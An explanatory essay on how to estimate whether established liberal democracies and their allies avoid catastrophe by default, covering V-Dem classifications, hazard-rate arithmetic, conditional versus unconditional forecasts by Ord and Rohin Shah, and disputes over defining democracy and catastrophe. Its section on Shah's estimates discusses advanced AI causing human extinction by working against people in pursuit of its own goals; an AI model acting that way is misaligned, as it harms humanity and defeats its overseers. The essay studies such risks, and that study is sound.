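# Will Liberal Democracies Avoid Catastrophe by Default? How to Assess the Probability

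## What exactly is being asked?

In a liberal democracy, voters choose their rulers in free and fair elections, and courts, a legislature and the law limit what those rulers may do. Most rich countries have been liberal democracies for decades, and in that time they have come through wars, depressions and pandemics. Political scientists, philosophers and forecasters disagree about how reassuring this record is when future dangers include nuclear war, engineered diseases and advanced artificial intelligence. Their dispute is essentially about how likely established liberal democracies and their allies are to avoid catastrophe by default, which roughly means without anyone adding to the efforts that governments, firms and citizens would make anyway.

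The question has no answer until we specify which countries, what outcome and what period it covers. If one person puts the chance of catastrophe at 1% and another at 50%, they may not disagree, because the first may be thinking of human extinction by 2050 and the second of an elected government somewhere turning into a dictatorship before 2100.

### Which states

The most detailed count of the world's democracies comes from Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem), a project at the University of Gothenburg that draws on ratings by thousands of country experts. Its yearly survey, *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026), defines liberal democracy by two components. The electoral component requires recurring free and fair elections, universal suffrage, officials who hold real power, parties that can form and compete freely, and enough freedom of speech, media and association to keep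 the contest reasonably level. The liberal component adds a legislature and courts that check the executive, and a rule of law that protects everyone's civil liberties equally. A state that meets only the electoral requirements is an electoral democracy. States that don't meet them are either electoral autocracies, which hold multiparty elections that are not free and fair, or closed autocracies, which hold no multiparty elections for the executive.

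Nord and colleagues counted 87 democracies and 92 autocracies at the end of 2025. Only 31 of the 87 were liberal democracies, with about 600 million people, or 7% of the world's population. Some countries are hard to classify, and allowing for measurement error, the number of democracies could be anywhere from 74 to 95.

Most people who worry about the fate of liberal democracy have in mind a narrower group, the established democracies, which are rich and have lasted for decades. These are the countries of Western Europe and North America, plus Japan, Australia, New Zealand and a few others. This group does not match V-Dem's top category. V-Dem classes the United Kingdom, Canada and (since 2025) the United States as electoral democracies, though each is close enough to the line that it might belong above it. A strict reading of "liberal democracy" would therefore exclude three of the countries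 that matter most to the answer. It seems more sensible to include them while remembering that their status as liberal democracies is in some doubt.

An ally here is a state that has a mutual defence arrangement with one or more established democracies. NATO's 32 members form the core of this group. By V-Dem's categories for 2025, sixteen are liberal democracies, thirteen are electoral democracies and three are electoral autocracies (Albania, Hungary and Türkiye). NATO decides by consensus, so any of those three can block a decision.

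The Indo-Pacific has no single alliance of this sort. It has five arrangements, which Erika de Wet, a professor of international law, describes in the Lieber Institute's *A Tale of Tenacity, Tensions, and Ambiguity* (2026). The United States has separate treaties with Japan, South Korea and the Philippines, and a joint one with Australia and New Zealand; a looser pact links Britain, Australia and New Zealand to Malaysia and Singapore. V-Dem rates two of these partners, the Philippines and Singapore, as electoral autocracies, while Taiwan, a liberal democracy, belongs to none of the five. De Wet finds that the arrangements legally oblige partners to consult and to consider a response, but not to fight for one another. It would therefore be a mistake to treat "liberal democracies and their allies" as one bloc whose members will either all avoid catastrophe or all suffer it.

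### Three outcomes under one word

"Catastrophe" can mean the breakdown of democracies, a global catastrophe or an existential catastrophe. Writers too often switch between these meanings, even though the probabilities differ greatly.

A democracy breaks down when voters can no longer remove their rulers by election. Backsliding is a decline in a democracy's quality that stops short of that point. Breakdown need not kill many people. Tunisia lost its democracy without a war, famine or plague. Kais Saied won the presidency in a free election in 2019, suspended parliament in 2021 and introduced a new constitution of his own design in 2022. Nord and colleagues class this as a self-coup, a seizure of extra powers by a leader already in office, and rank it among the six steepest one-year falls in liberal democracy worldwide since 2000.

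A global catastrophe is an event that kills a large share of humanity. ÓhÉigeartaigh (2025), in a review of the field titled *Extinction of the human species*, explains that how large is a matter of convention. One well-known proposal sets the threshold at 10 million deaths or 10 trillion dollars of damage. The Global Challenges Foundation sets it at 10% of the world's population, which today would mean over 800 million people, and a 2022 forecasting tournament used more than 10% of humanity within five years. The choice affects which past events count as global catastrophes. The Second World War killed some 60 to 75 million people, around 3% of those then alive, and the 1918 influenza killed between 1% and 5%. Both easily meet the first threshold but fall well short of the others.

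The war also shows that democracies can survive mass death. Britain, the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand still had elected governments when it ended. France, the Netherlands and Norway lost theirs to German occupation and restored them within about a year of liberation.

The third outcome is the gravest and the hardest to define. Ord's influential book *The Precipice* (2020) calls a risk existential if it threatens to destroy humanity's long-term potential. Extinction would do that, as would a permanent collapse of civilisation or an inescapable dystopia. *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (Greaves, 2023) gives the example of an oppressive totalitarian regime that uses advanced technology to take permanent control of the whole world. Such a regime would count even if it came to power with few deaths.

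A global catastrophe can also be enormous without being existential. ÓhÉigeartaigh cites modelling by Xia and colleagues in which smoke from cities burning in a nuclear war between Russia and the United States dims the sun, and the resulting famine kills more than 5 billion people. (Reisner and colleagues expect less soot and a milder outcome.) Even so, he thinks nuclear war is unlikely to cause extinction directly. It would still be an existential catastrophe if the survivors never rebuilt an advanced civilisation.

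This dependence on the far future makes the concept awkward to use. Greaves points out that a witness to a worldwide totalitarian takeover could not know whether it would last, and therefore whether an existential catastrophe had just happened. She considers instead counting an event as existential if it greatly lowers the *expected* value of the future, which is the average value of the possible futures, weighted by their probability. Cremer and Kemp, in *Democratising Risk*, object to any definition based on lost value, arguing that it ties the whole field to one group's idea of what is valuable. This objection is weaker for the other two outcomes, since people with very different ethics can agree on whether an election was free or how many people died.

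The three outcomes are distinct but not independent. Extinction or a permanent world dictatorship would end every democracy, so the chance that all liberal democracies end can hardly be lower than the chance of an existential catastrophe, and it could be far higher. Democracies can also suffer a catastrophe in which they played no part. In the same modelling, a nuclear war between India and Pakistan, both of which V-Dem now rates as electoral autocracies, causes more than 2 billion deaths. The famine might reach even well-run democracies.

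### What a probability means here

An insurer can work out the chance of a house fire from how often houses have caught fire in the past. The chance of a democracy breaking down can be estimated in a similar way, because many democracies have broken down. Human extinction has never happened, so there are no past cases to count. The probability of an event like this has to be a degree of belief, which is a number between 0 and 1 for how confident someone is, given the evidence, that the event will happen.

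Such numbers are personal, but they can be tested. If a forecaster gives a 10% chance to each of a hundred events, about ten of them should occur. Forecasters have passed this test mostly on questions that resolve within a year or two, and it is unclear whether good performance there carries over to questions about 2100. Ord offers his estimates as personal judgements about the next hundred years and asks readers to trust them only to the right order of magnitude; each, he writes, could easily be three times too high or too low. Michael Aird, in *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates* (2020), found even that margin surprisingly narrow for such a subject, and his surprise seems reasonable.

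The probability depends heavily on which outcome is being forecast. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2022 forecasting tournament that included specialists and superforecasters (people with a proven record of accurate short-range forecasts). The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* (2023) reports that the median superforecaster gave a 9% chance of a global catastrophe by 2100, but only a 1% chance of human extinction by then.

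Both figures carry a date, and they would mean little without one. Given enough time almost any possible disaster becomes likely. To compare estimates with different time horizons, analysts convert them to a hazard rate, the probability that an event happens in a given year, provided it has not happened yet. Call it *h*. The chance of getting through one year is 1 − *h*. The chance of getting through two is (1 − *h*) × (1 − *h*), and if the rate stays constant the chance of getting through *n* years is (1 − *h*)ⁿ. The chance that the event happens at some point in those years is whatever remains:

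P = 1 − (1 − *h*)ⁿ

With a hazard rate of 0.1% a year, this comes to 9.5% over a century. With 1% a year it comes to 63% rather than 100%, because in many possible histories the event happens before the later years arrive. The formula can also convert a total probability into an annual rate, so a 9% chance between 2022 and 2100 corresponds to a steady hazard of about 0.12% a year. For comparison, ÓhÉigeartaigh reports an estimate that the extinction hazard from natural causes such as asteroids and volcanoes is below 1 in 870,000 a year, or about 1 in 8,700 a century.

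Hazard rates can change over time, and much of the disagreement between optimists and pessimists is about whether they are rising or falling. The table applies the same arithmetic to changing rates.

| Hazard rate per year | Chance of the event within 100 years |
|---|---|
| 0.01%, constant | 1.0% |
| 0.1%, constant | 9.5% |
| 1%, constant | 63% |
| 0.1% at first, halving every 20 years | 3.8% |
| 0.1% at first, doubling every 20 years | 46% |

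Two people could agree entirely about how dangerous this year is and still end up at 4% and 46% for the century.

One country's hazard rate for breakdown is of little use for forecasting what will happen to a group until someone specifies how many members have to fail. If 31 liberal democracies each have a 0.1% yearly chance of breaking down, and their fates are independent, any given one has a better than 90% chance of lasting the century, but the chance that at least one breaks down is about 96%. "Liberal democracies will survive" is therefore a very different forecast from "every liberal democracy will survive." In reality, a great war or a new technology could strike many countries at once, so the loss of the whole group is much more likely than this calculation implies.

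### Why people ask

The answer affects how we should use money, talent and political attention. People who think the default is safe can go on supporting ordinary institutions, such as courts, health agencies and diplomatic services, at about the present level. People who think the institutions are sound in principle but decaying will want to reform them. People who think the default is too dangerous have a reason to make special efforts that nobody would otherwise make. It is hard to choose sensibly among these courses without at least a rough idea of the probability. Other things matter too, because a small chance of an enormous loss can justify a good deal of spending if the spending works. Ord is pessimistic about the default, but he argues that people can reduce the greatest risks because those risks come from human action.

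Optimists point out that elected leaders who fail to protect their people tend to lose office. They can also cite *Democratic Resilience*, a post in an ongoing literature review on societal collapse, for the view that democracies have generally managed the crises of recent decades better than other states. They expect electoral incentives to produce an adequate response to new dangers as those dangers become clear.

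Pessimists reply, following Ord, that humanity's power to destroy itself has grown much faster than its wisdom, and that the world escaped nuclear war in 1962 partly by luck. Democracies learn largely by correcting their mistakes, but an existential catastrophe would leave nobody able to correct the mistake that caused it.

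## What does "by default" leave out?

In *The Precipice*, Ord puts the risk of existential catastrophe over the next hundred years at about one in six. This is an all-things-considered estimate, which allows for people noticing the danger and acting on it. In an interview by Wiblin, Koehler and Harris (2020), *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity’s potential futures*, he guessed that the risk would be about one in three under business as usual, with concern and effort staying at today's level. Ord compares the difference to Russian roulette. Humanity was on course to play with two bullets in the gun, he expects it to take one out first, and with real effort it might take out the other.

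### Warnings and forecasts

A business-as-usual estimate is a warning about what will happen unless people act. An all-things-considered estimate is a forecast. Suppose, to take invented figures, that a new technology brings a 40% risk of catastrophe if nobody responds to it. There is a 75% chance that governments and firms will respond, and a response would cut the risk to 8%. The forecast is the average of the two cases, weighted by how likely each is:

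(25% × 40%) + (75% × 8%) = 10% + 6% = 16%

So someone can warn of a 40% risk and forecast a 16% risk without changing their mind. If they trusted governments less and put the chance of a response at 50%, their forecast would rise to 24%, but their warning would stay at 40%.

People may be more likely to respond to real dangers than to false alarms. Ord told Wiblin and colleagues that if the risks are as large as he thinks, that will become obvious and people will react. The cases in which nobody responds would then include many false alarms, so the risk in those cases would be lower than the risk of ignoring a real danger. The sum should use the risk in the cases where nobody responds, whereas a warning is usually about the risk of ignoring a real danger. Both are 40% in the example, but in reality they could differ a good deal.

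The forecast alone is a poor guide to whether effort is worthwhile. Another danger might carry a 16% risk that no one could reduce, and money spent on preventing it would be wasted. In the example, a response removes four fifths of the risk. Ord partly concedes this, saying that one in three may in some sense be the better headline figure because it shows how much humanity could gain by responding well.

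Even his two numbers are consistent with very different views of how reliable governments are. The risk falls from one in three to one in six if a response is certain and halves the risk, or if there is only an even chance of a response but it removes the risk completely.

Ord still prefers the lower figure. He writes in *The Precipice* that business-as-usual numbers would have been misleading, since they overstate the chance that a catastrophe happens. He also thinks that a probability normally means one's best guess that something will happen, and that "business as usual" is hard to define. The phrase could mean that effort stays level or that it keeps growing at its present rate. If spending on safety has been rising by 10% a year, the second reading implies nearly seven times as much spending after 20 years as the first. Ord admits that his own choice also has a problem, because his forecast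 depends partly on whether people take his advice.

Readers easily confuse the two estimates. *Risky Business*, from the American nonprofit Nuclear Threat Initiative, reports Ord's estimate as a one-in-six chance of human extinction "if we don't move to reduce these threats". That condition belongs to Ord's higher estimate. The report also narrows existential catastrophe to extinction. Anyone who relied on it would take the risk without further action to be half what Ord thinks it is. They would also think that future action could bring the risk below one in six, when Ord's figure already assumes a good deal of that action.

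In 2020, Ord expected near misses and the visible power of new technologies to alert people to the danger. Covid partly tested that expectation. In his 2024 talk *The Precipice Revisited*, Ord recalls that specialists had expected governments to panic about future pandemics and then lose interest. The panic never came, and new spending on biodefence was weak in Britain and weaker in the United States. Governments responded more strongly to artificial intelligence. Within about a year of ChatGPT's release, 28 countries and the EU had signed a declaration on the risks of advanced AI, and Britain and the United States had each launched a safety institute. Those measures may or may not reduce the risk much, but the chance of a response clearly varies from one danger to another, so it would be a mistake to use one figure for all of them.

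### Shah's estimate and its condition

A well-known estimate by Rohin Shah shows how much a probability can depend on its exact condition. In August 2019, Shah, then a doctoral student working on AI safety at Berkeley, gave an interview that AI Impacts published as *Conversation with Rohin Shah*. An interviewer asked how likely it was that "by default things go well, without additional intervention by us". He answered 80 to 90%, leaning towards 90%.

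The summary by AI Impacts is more exact. It puts Shah's estimate at a roughly 90% chance that advanced AI will not cause human extinction by working against people in pursuit of its own goals, even if current longtermists (people who give great weight to the far future) make no additional effort. *Rohin Shah on reasons for AI optimism* (Bergal, 2019) shortens this to a 90% chance that AI systems will be "safe without additional intervention", which omits whose intervention Shah meant and which harm. Shah had set aside every other existential risk from AI, and he assumed that some safety work would be done. He expected AI to improve gradually and ordinary researchers to correct faults as they appeared, partly because extinction would be as bad for the developers as for everyone else.

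Shah later estimated the risk with longtermists' efforts included. He reasoned that if those efforts could halve the risk, his 10% would fall to 5%, a number he called "very made up", even more so than the 10%. He then decided he had underweighted the possibility of AI jumping suddenly from below human ability to far above it. He added about 5 percentage points to the 10% and 4 to the 5%, which makes roughly 15% without longtermists and 9% with them. The additions imply that he thought longtermists could do little about a sudden jump.

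Shah and Ord disagreed about the risk from unaligned AI, although Shah's original estimate and Ord's estimate for this century were both 10%. Ord's figure already allows for everybody's efforts to reduce the risk, and it includes about an even chance that nobody builds an AI more intelligent than humanity by 2120. If somebody does, Ord puts the risk at one in five, while Shah's comparable number before the revision was about one in twenty. Shah worked out this fourfold gap himself and thought it small, given how uncertain both of them were.

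Shah now heads safety and alignment at Google DeepMind for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most kinds of mental work. In an interview Wiblin recorded in December 2025 for 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, Shah said he had seen no argument that makes catastrophic misalignment the expected result by default, though the arguments make it plausible enough to justify a lot of work. Misalignment means an AI has goals its makers did not intend. Wiblin also quotes him as saying that company safety teams are probably the biggest technical force for making AI safe. In 2019, Bergal described Shah as a prominent member of the effective altruism community, where much of longtermism began. Some longtermist work now takes place inside Google, so it is no longer clear what "no additional effort by longtermists" would mean.

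### Where to draw the line

A safety law, a protest movement and a philanthropic grant can all reduce a risk, so the probability of avoiding catastrophe by default depends on which of them the default includes. The table extends the invented example to five possible baselines. It assumes that the risk would be 60% if today's protections disappeared. It also assumes that special interventions, meaning efforts by people who act because they think the default is too dangerous, raise the chance of a response from 50% to 75%, and that one foundation's grant accounts for three of those 25 percentage points.

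| Baseline | New safety law | New protest movement | New grant | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protective effort at all | out | out | out | 60% |
| Effort frozen at today's level | out | out | out | 40% |
| Ordinary politics and business, without special interventions | in, if it would pass anyway | unclear | out | 24% |
| Everything except one foundation's grant | in | in | out | 17% |
| Everything that will actually happen | in | in | in | 16% |

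Hardly anyone defends the first baseline, but it is easy to assume without noticing. Koehler asked Ord whether this was what he meant by "business as usual", and Ord said it was not.

Freezing effort at today's level is a bad test of democracies in particular. Elections, a free press and independent courts are ways of changing course when something goes wrong, but under this baseline, the course never changes. A pessimist who relies on it has ruled out what optimists say will save us. With the last baseline, "by default" adds nothing to the question, which is simply whether democracies will avoid catastrophe. The fourth suits a foundation deciding whether to make the grant, since its money would buy the difference between 17% and 16%.

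The third baseline comes closest to what people usually mean by the question. (Bostrom's "semi-anarchic default condition" refers to something different, a world order with weak policing and weak global governance.) It is also the hardest to apply, because special interventions are hard to separate from ordinary politics. New START, a treaty that limited American and Russian nuclear weapons until it expired in February 2026, is an example. Ord credits groups working for arms reduction with helping to persuade the American government to create it, and one donor, the MacArthur Foundation, provided about 45% of the money in that field. If those grants count as a special intervention, the treaty was partly the result of one, even though it looks like ordinary statecraft. MacArthur has since withdrawn from the field, so anyone who had assumed that effort would stay at its old level was too optimistic.

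Special interventions can also become routine. In 1980 scientists proposed that an asteroid had killed the dinosaurs. Astronomers then warned Congress of the danger and won support from both parties for a programme to search the sky, while a comet's collision with Jupiter and two Hollywood films kept the public interested. Astronomers have now found about 95% of the asteroids between one and ten kilometres across that pass near the Earth. A forecaster in 1980 might well have called such a programme a special intervention, but a forecaster today would treat it as part of the default.

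The third baseline therefore needs a date. It includes whatever governments, firms and citizens already do on that date, and whatever their past behaviour suggests they would do next. Citizens of democracies often protest when they are frightened, so the baseline includes some protest and excludes only the extra organising that worried donors pay for. People will still disagree about particular cases, so it is better to publish several estimates than to argue over the correct one. Climate scientists already publish estimates this way. The UN Environment Programme's *Emissions Gap Report 2025* (2025) projects 2.8°C of warming this century under current policies, and 2.3 to 2.5°C if governments carry out their pledges in full.

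### Predictions that change the outcome

Publishing a forecast can change the risk, as *Predictions about catastrophic risks are often self-defeating*, a post on forecasting disasters, explains. If experts announce that a disaster is likely, policymakers get scared and prevent it, which makes the forecast wrong. If experts announce that it is unlikely, policymakers relax and the disaster becomes more likely, so that forecast turns out to be wrong too.

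An accurate forecast is still possible. Suppose in the example that the chance of a response depends on the published risk, rising steadily from 55% if experts publish zero to 100% if they publish 36%. Publishing 30% would then bring the true risk down to 10.4%, while publishing 4% would leave it at 20.8%. But if experts publish 16%, the chance of a response is 75% and the true risk is also 16%. A reader of the post pointed out that there is usually a number that matches the true risk once published. As the published number climbs from 0 to 100%, the true risk starts at or above it and ends at or below it, so the two must be equal somewhere, provided that the true risk never jumps.

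Sometimes a small change in the forecast makes the risk jump. Suppose a government acts only on forecasts above 10%, and the risk is 40% if it doesn't act and 8% if it does. No single forecast can then be right, because any forecast up to 10% is too low and any higher one is too high.

The post recommends conditional predictions. Experts can publish a 40% chance of disaster without a response and 8% with one, and both can remain true however the public reacts. This seems the best remedy available, but someone still has to estimate the chance of a response, and people easily drop the condition when they repeat the estimate, as they did with Ord's. A warning is also harder to check than a forecast, because if people respond and no disaster follows, nobody finds out whether the 40% was right.

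Experts may also have a reason to sound gloomier than they are, since an optimistic prediction can defeat itself. Stefan Schubert's *Sleepwalk bias, self-defeating predictions and existential risk* suggests that climate scientists are more alarming in the popular media than in their papers because a forecast that assumed people would act might weaken the concern that leads them to act. Others may be sincerely too gloomy because of what Schubert calls "sleepwalk bias", the habit of underestimating how far people will act to avoid disaster.

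### Lowering a risk and learning that it was low

An estimate of risk can fall because people made the world safer or because they learned that it had been safer all along. Ord illustrates this distinction with two pieces of good news about the climate. The first is that emissions are now heading for a path well below the worst of the standard scenarios, which Ord credits to action. The second concerns climate sensitivity, the warming that would follow from doubling the carbon dioxide in the air. For 40 years scientists had put it at between 1.5 and 4.5°C, with about a one-in-six chance that it was higher. Better evidence, rather than any action, has now led the UN's climate panel to narrow the likely range to between 2.5 and 4°C.

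In the invented example, the forecast could fall from 16% to 12.8% in two ways. Campaigners might raise the chance of a response from 75% to 85%, or scientists might discover that the technology is a fifth less dangerous than they had thought, with a 32% risk if nobody responds and 6.4% if somebody does. The warning, which is the risk if nobody responds, stays at 40% in the first case and drops to 32% in the second. If the lower forecast led people to stop worrying and stop responding, the risk in the first case would rise to 40%.

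It can be hard to tell which has happened. Nobody can observe the emissions that the world would have produced without climate policy. If the worst scenario was never very likely, some of the improvement that Ord credits to action really came from better evidence about the risk. Experts expected to wait at least two years for a Covid vaccine, but several were ready within one. That success both lowered the risk from the pandemic and showed that humanity could respond to a new disease faster than experts had thought.

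A change in method can also change an estimate. UNEP's projection of warming under current policies fell from 3.1°C to 2.8°C in a single year. According to Inside Climate News' *New UN Report Warns of Lagging Climate Action*, new national plans and measures accounted for two thirds of the drop, and a change in how UNEP calculates the projection accounted for the remaining 0.1°C.

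## Is the question empirical, analytic or normative?

Whether liberal democracies will avoid catastrophe by default is partly an empirical question, partly an analytic one and partly a normative one. A question is empirical if its answer depends on what happens in the world, analytic if the answer follows from the meanings of the words, and normative if it depends on what is good or what people ought to do. People who use the same method can therefore still differ in their estimates of how safe democracies are, because they mean different things by the same words or care about different outcomes. "Will France hold a free election in 2032?" is empirical. "Can a state without elections be a liberal democracy?" is analytic, at least for anyone who accepts V-Dem's definition. "Would losing elections be a catastrophe if everyone stayed rich and safe?" is largely normative.

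### What evidence can settle

One precise version of the question is whether, at the end of 2050, voters will be able to remove their rulers by election in at least 25 of the 31 states that V-Dem rated as liberal democracies at the end of 2025. This version is empirical, because in 2051 anyone could count those states. Until then, people with very different politics can use past rates of breakdown and forecasts of war as evidence. Versions about what would have happened without a special intervention are harder to check, but they are still empirical. Historians, for example, use evidence to argue about whether the First World War would have broken out without the assassination in Sarajevo.

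Definitions can change an empirical finding. The political scientists Jason Brownlee and Kenny Miao argued that backsliding is not closely linked to breakdown and that wealth protects democracies from breakdown. *The Value of “Tyrannophobia”* (2022), a reply in the *Journal of Democracy*, objects that they do not distinguish backsliding from breakdown sharply enough. Suppose ten rich democracies are in decline. In two of them, the opposition may still run for office, but the government controls the broadcasters and the election commission so thoroughly that it can hardly lose. A researcher who classifies those two as backsliding will find no breakdowns among the ten, while one who classifies them as breakdowns will find a rate of 20%.

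### Answers that are true by definition

V-Dem's definition of liberal democracy requires a government to protect everyone's civil liberties equally, and a government that massacres a minority of its own citizens does not do so. Someone who applies the definition strictly, year by year, can therefore say that no liberal democracy commits such massacres. No evidence could prove them wrong, because any state that began a massacre would no longer count as a liberal democracy.

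"Liberal democracies avoid catastrophe" can become true in the same empty way if countries that stop being liberal democracies are no longer counted. Suppose only five of the 31 remain in 2060, and the other 26 are dictatorships or ruins. All five hold free elections and obey their courts, so the liberal democracies of 2060 are doing well. The statement would hold even if none were left, since there would be no exceptions to it. A French citizen who wants to know whether France is safe learns only that it will be safe if it remains a liberal democracy.

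The remedy is to fix the list of liberal democracies in advance. In sport, as W. B. Gallie (1956) notes in *Essentially Contested Concepts*, a team that wins an annual title remains "the champions" for the year, even if it then plays badly. Likewise, if the question is about the states that were liberal democracies on 31 December 2025, a massacre by one of them in 2040 counts against the group, even if that state is no longer considered a liberal democracy.

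The choice of date also matters, because the United States was on V-Dem's list of liberal democracies at the end of 2024 but not at the end of 2025. Anyone who starts from the earlier list has to count the United States' decline, which the later list allows them to ignore, along with whatever happens to the country next. It is therefore safer to choose the date before looking at which countries are doing well.

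A dated list works well for asking what will happen to certain countries and their people, but less well for asking whether democratic institutions prevent disasters. If a country on the list becomes a dictatorship in 2030 and starts a nuclear war in 2050, the war counts toward the listed countries' record, but it would be odd to blame it on elections and courts that had been gone for twenty years. A researcher studying institutions should instead record what they were like shortly before each disaster, without using the disaster itself as evidence.

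Pessimists can also make their view true by definition. If they count every successful response as a special intervention because it was evidently needed, then no danger that required a response is ever averted by default. A dated baseline prevents this for the same reason that a dated list does.

### Why people can't just agree on what democracy is

Gallie thought that some concepts are "essentially contested", meaning that using them properly involves endless disputes about their proper use. He illustrated this with an imaginary championship in a game like skittles. There are no points or judges, and the champion is whichever team plays best. Supporters of one team care most about the speed of the bowling, and others care most about its direction. They are all arguing about the same game, yet no general principle could settle the dispute.

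He listed seven conditions for such a concept, and thought that democracy came close enough to meeting them.

| Condition | The imaginary championship | Democracy |
|---|---|---|
| The word praises an achievement | Champions play the game best | To call a decision democratic is usually to commend it |
| The achievement has several parts | Speed, direction, height, swerve and spin | Power to remove governments, equal access to office, active participation |
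| People can rank the parts differently | One team relies on speed, another on direction | Some put elections first, others participation |
| Its standards shift unpredictably with circumstances | A new alley or a different light may call for a new style | People expect more or less as politics allows |
| Each side knows that others dispute its use | Fans try to win over rival fans | Parties and states use the word to attack and to defend |
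| All sides accept the authority of a common model | An earlier team that everyone admires | A long tradition of revolts against inequality |
| Competition plausibly improves the achievement | Rivalry makes every team better | Uncertain, since the dispute may only inflame conflicts |

A concept that meets only the first five conditions might simply be confused. The last two are meant to show that people are arguing about the same thing and may have good reason to continue.

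Gallie's account is a problem for V-Dem's definition, which begins with elections. Westerners commonly treat the power to vote out a government as an absolute requirement of democracy, which Gallie thought was a confusion. A society with great equality and constant participation might respond to public opinion fairly well without competing parties. Someone with that view could say that a forecast about V-Dem's 31 states is not really a forecast about democracy.

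A forecaster doesn't have to settle this argument. The Loop's *Democracy*, a post on a political science blog, advises that the most important thing is to make explicit which meaning one relies on. A forecast about "states that V-Dem rates as liberal democracies" can be good even if philosophers never agree on which states deserve the name. A critic who cares most about participation can ask for a second forecast about that.

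"Catastrophe" does not strictly fit Gallie's account, because it names a loss rather than an achievement. But calling something a great loss requires some idea of what was worth having, and people disagree about that at least as much as they disagree about democracy.

### How good does a future have to be?

Suppose democracy disappeared everywhere and never came back, but most people lived about as well as the residents of Hanoi do now. Would that be an existential catastrophe?

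Vietnam is a one-party state, yet the average person in Hanoi probably does not feel they are living through a disaster. Most of the world's people already live under autocracies, and economic growth may improve their lives further. The end of democracy would still be bad compared with today, because massacres and famines have been much more common under dictatorships, but it need not make most lives miserable. The loss looks much greater when compared with the best that humanity could have achieved. On Ord's definition, the end of democracy could well be an existential catastrophe, because a world stuck for ever at the level of present-day Hanoi may have lost most of its potential.

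Some of this dispute is empirical. Democracies may take more people's values into account when they make lasting decisions, and free argument may help people correct bad values. If so, permanent autocracy could prevent humanity from finding out what a much better world would be like. Someone who is convinced that people correct bad values just as well under autocracy would have less reason to call an autocratic victory a catastrophe. But two people could agree on all these facts and still disagree about how much it matters that nobody can vote.

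In *No Easy Eutopia* (2025), an essay published by the research nonprofit Forethought, William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse call a future "mostly great" only if it has at least half the value of the best feasible one, which they place at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go. They argue that even a "common-sense utopia", in which a hundred billion happy people live in peace and freedom on a restored Earth, or beyond it if they choose, might fall far short of this standard. It could be tiny compared with a civilisation spread across the galaxy. Its people might also mistreat digital minds without realising it, or provide endless pleasure when knowledge and friendship matter as well.

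They use gambles to explain what "half the value" means. A future is worth less than half as much as a near-best one if a coin toss between the near-best future and early extinction would be better than having that future for certain. If their view is right, there are many seemingly wonderful futures that we should turn down, even if guaranteed, for a 60% chance of a near-best future and a 40% chance of extinction. They admit that this is not intuitively obvious, and few voters seem likely to agree to such a gamble.

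They also point out that many ordinary moral views imply the world is already in a moral catastrophe. According to most religions, most people follow the wrong faith. Opponents of abortion count more than 70 million abortions a year, and people who care equally about everyone see millions of children dying of easily preventable diseases. For people who hold these views, the established democracies are already part of a catastrophe, so it makes little sense to ask whether they will avoid one.

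A low score on this scale does not imply that life in that future is hardly worth living. A comment in *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* notes that our own world, even without all its suffering, might score no higher than a hundred-thousandth of the value of the best feasible future.

The label can also obscure large losses of value. Forethought's *Against Maxipok*, which summarises a paper by MacAskill and Guive Assadi, treats a catastrophe as existential only if it makes the future roughly as bad as extinction would. It gives the example of a world government that would cut the risk of extinction from 1% to zero, but would lock in authoritarian control and make the whole future 5% less valuable. If a free future is worth 100 points and extinction is worth none, the status quo is worth 99 points on average and the world government 95. Someone who cared only about existential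 catastrophe would choose the world government, even though its expected value is four points lower.

Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib instead judge institutions by their expected results, without requiring the future to reach any particular standard. In *Liberalism Forever*, they imagine a small group of good people who could try to seize power, end democracy and steer society towards half of all possible value, with a 20% chance of success. If failure is worth nothing, the attempt is worth 10% on average. Keeping markets and democracy would yield 45% for certain. Goldstein and Salib would choose democracy even though it can never reach 50%, and they would still choose it if it achieved only 10%, provided nothing else did better.

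This seems a sound way to choose between institutions, but it doesn't establish whether catastrophe will happen, since even the best available institution may still fail to prevent it. It also requires a value judgment about what the percentages measure. Goldstein and Salib rely mainly on how far people get what they want, and they concede that permanently fixed values would be more worrying on theories that prize particular goods such as friendship or art.

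A middle course is to measure the loss against what would have happened anyway. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, propose this for AI agents. An agent does harm if it leaves the world worse than it would have been without the agent. A robot that knocks over a vase does harm, but not catastrophic harm. They therefore measure how far the agent lowers the world's value towards that of a world unrelated to human preferences. If the world without the agent is worth 100 and the unrelated world is worth zero, an agent that leaves a world worth 20 has removed four fifths of the value.

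The same distinction is useful for democracies. A merely pleasant future may fall far short of the best feasible one without taking away anything people already have. It seems better here to measure losses from something like the present, because that is closer to what most people mean by "catastrophe". Anyone who prefers to measure from the best feasible future can still do that, but should say so, because almost every forecast will then look much worse.

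### Do definitions hide values?

Cremer and Kemp argue in *Democratising Risk* that the usual definitions of existential risk contain hidden moral assumptions. They criticize, among others, Bostrom's early definition, which treats a permanent failure to reach "technological maturity" as an existential catastrophe. By that definition, a billion years of fair and sustainable life without much new technology would be an existential catastrophe, just as extinction would. They think most people would find this strange.

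Ord's definition seems to avoid the problem by leaving "potential" open. He hopes that humanity will first make itself safe and then work out, in a long period of reflection, what its potential is. Cremer and Kemp reply that nobody can identify threats to humanity's potential without already having some idea of what that potential is. Ord also counts a permanent collapse to life without agriculture as an existential catastrophe, and they ask why someone who mainly values virtue, freedom or equality should agree. They argue that vague definitions can be worse than Bostrom's, because readers can at least see Bostrom's values and reject them.

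Such choices matter especially for liberal democracies. Bostrom has suggested that extreme surveillance and policing may be needed to protect the world from dangerous technology. Some people might accept this if survival required it, but others would see it as a disaster in itself, especially if an authoritarian state took control of the system.

The best answer, which Cremer and Kemp partly concede, is that almost everyone agrees human extinction would be bad, even if they disagree about why. Judging at least one outcome to be bad therefore does not depend on a controversial idea of the good life. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) proposes that "existential risk" should primarily mean the risk of extinction. This definition would avoid much of the argument about values, but it would also exclude permanent tyranny, one of the outcomes that citizens of a democracy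 have most reason to fear.

It seems better to keep tyranny among the outcomes to forecast and define it in terms that people can check. A forecaster could estimate the chance that by 2100 a single government rules the world and has held no free election for 20 years. This follows the spirit of Cremer and Kemp's proposal to study the probability of catastrophes separately from the ethics of extinction and of different kinds of society. They accept that risk analysis will always involve some values, and in this case someone still has to decide that tyranny is worth forecasting.

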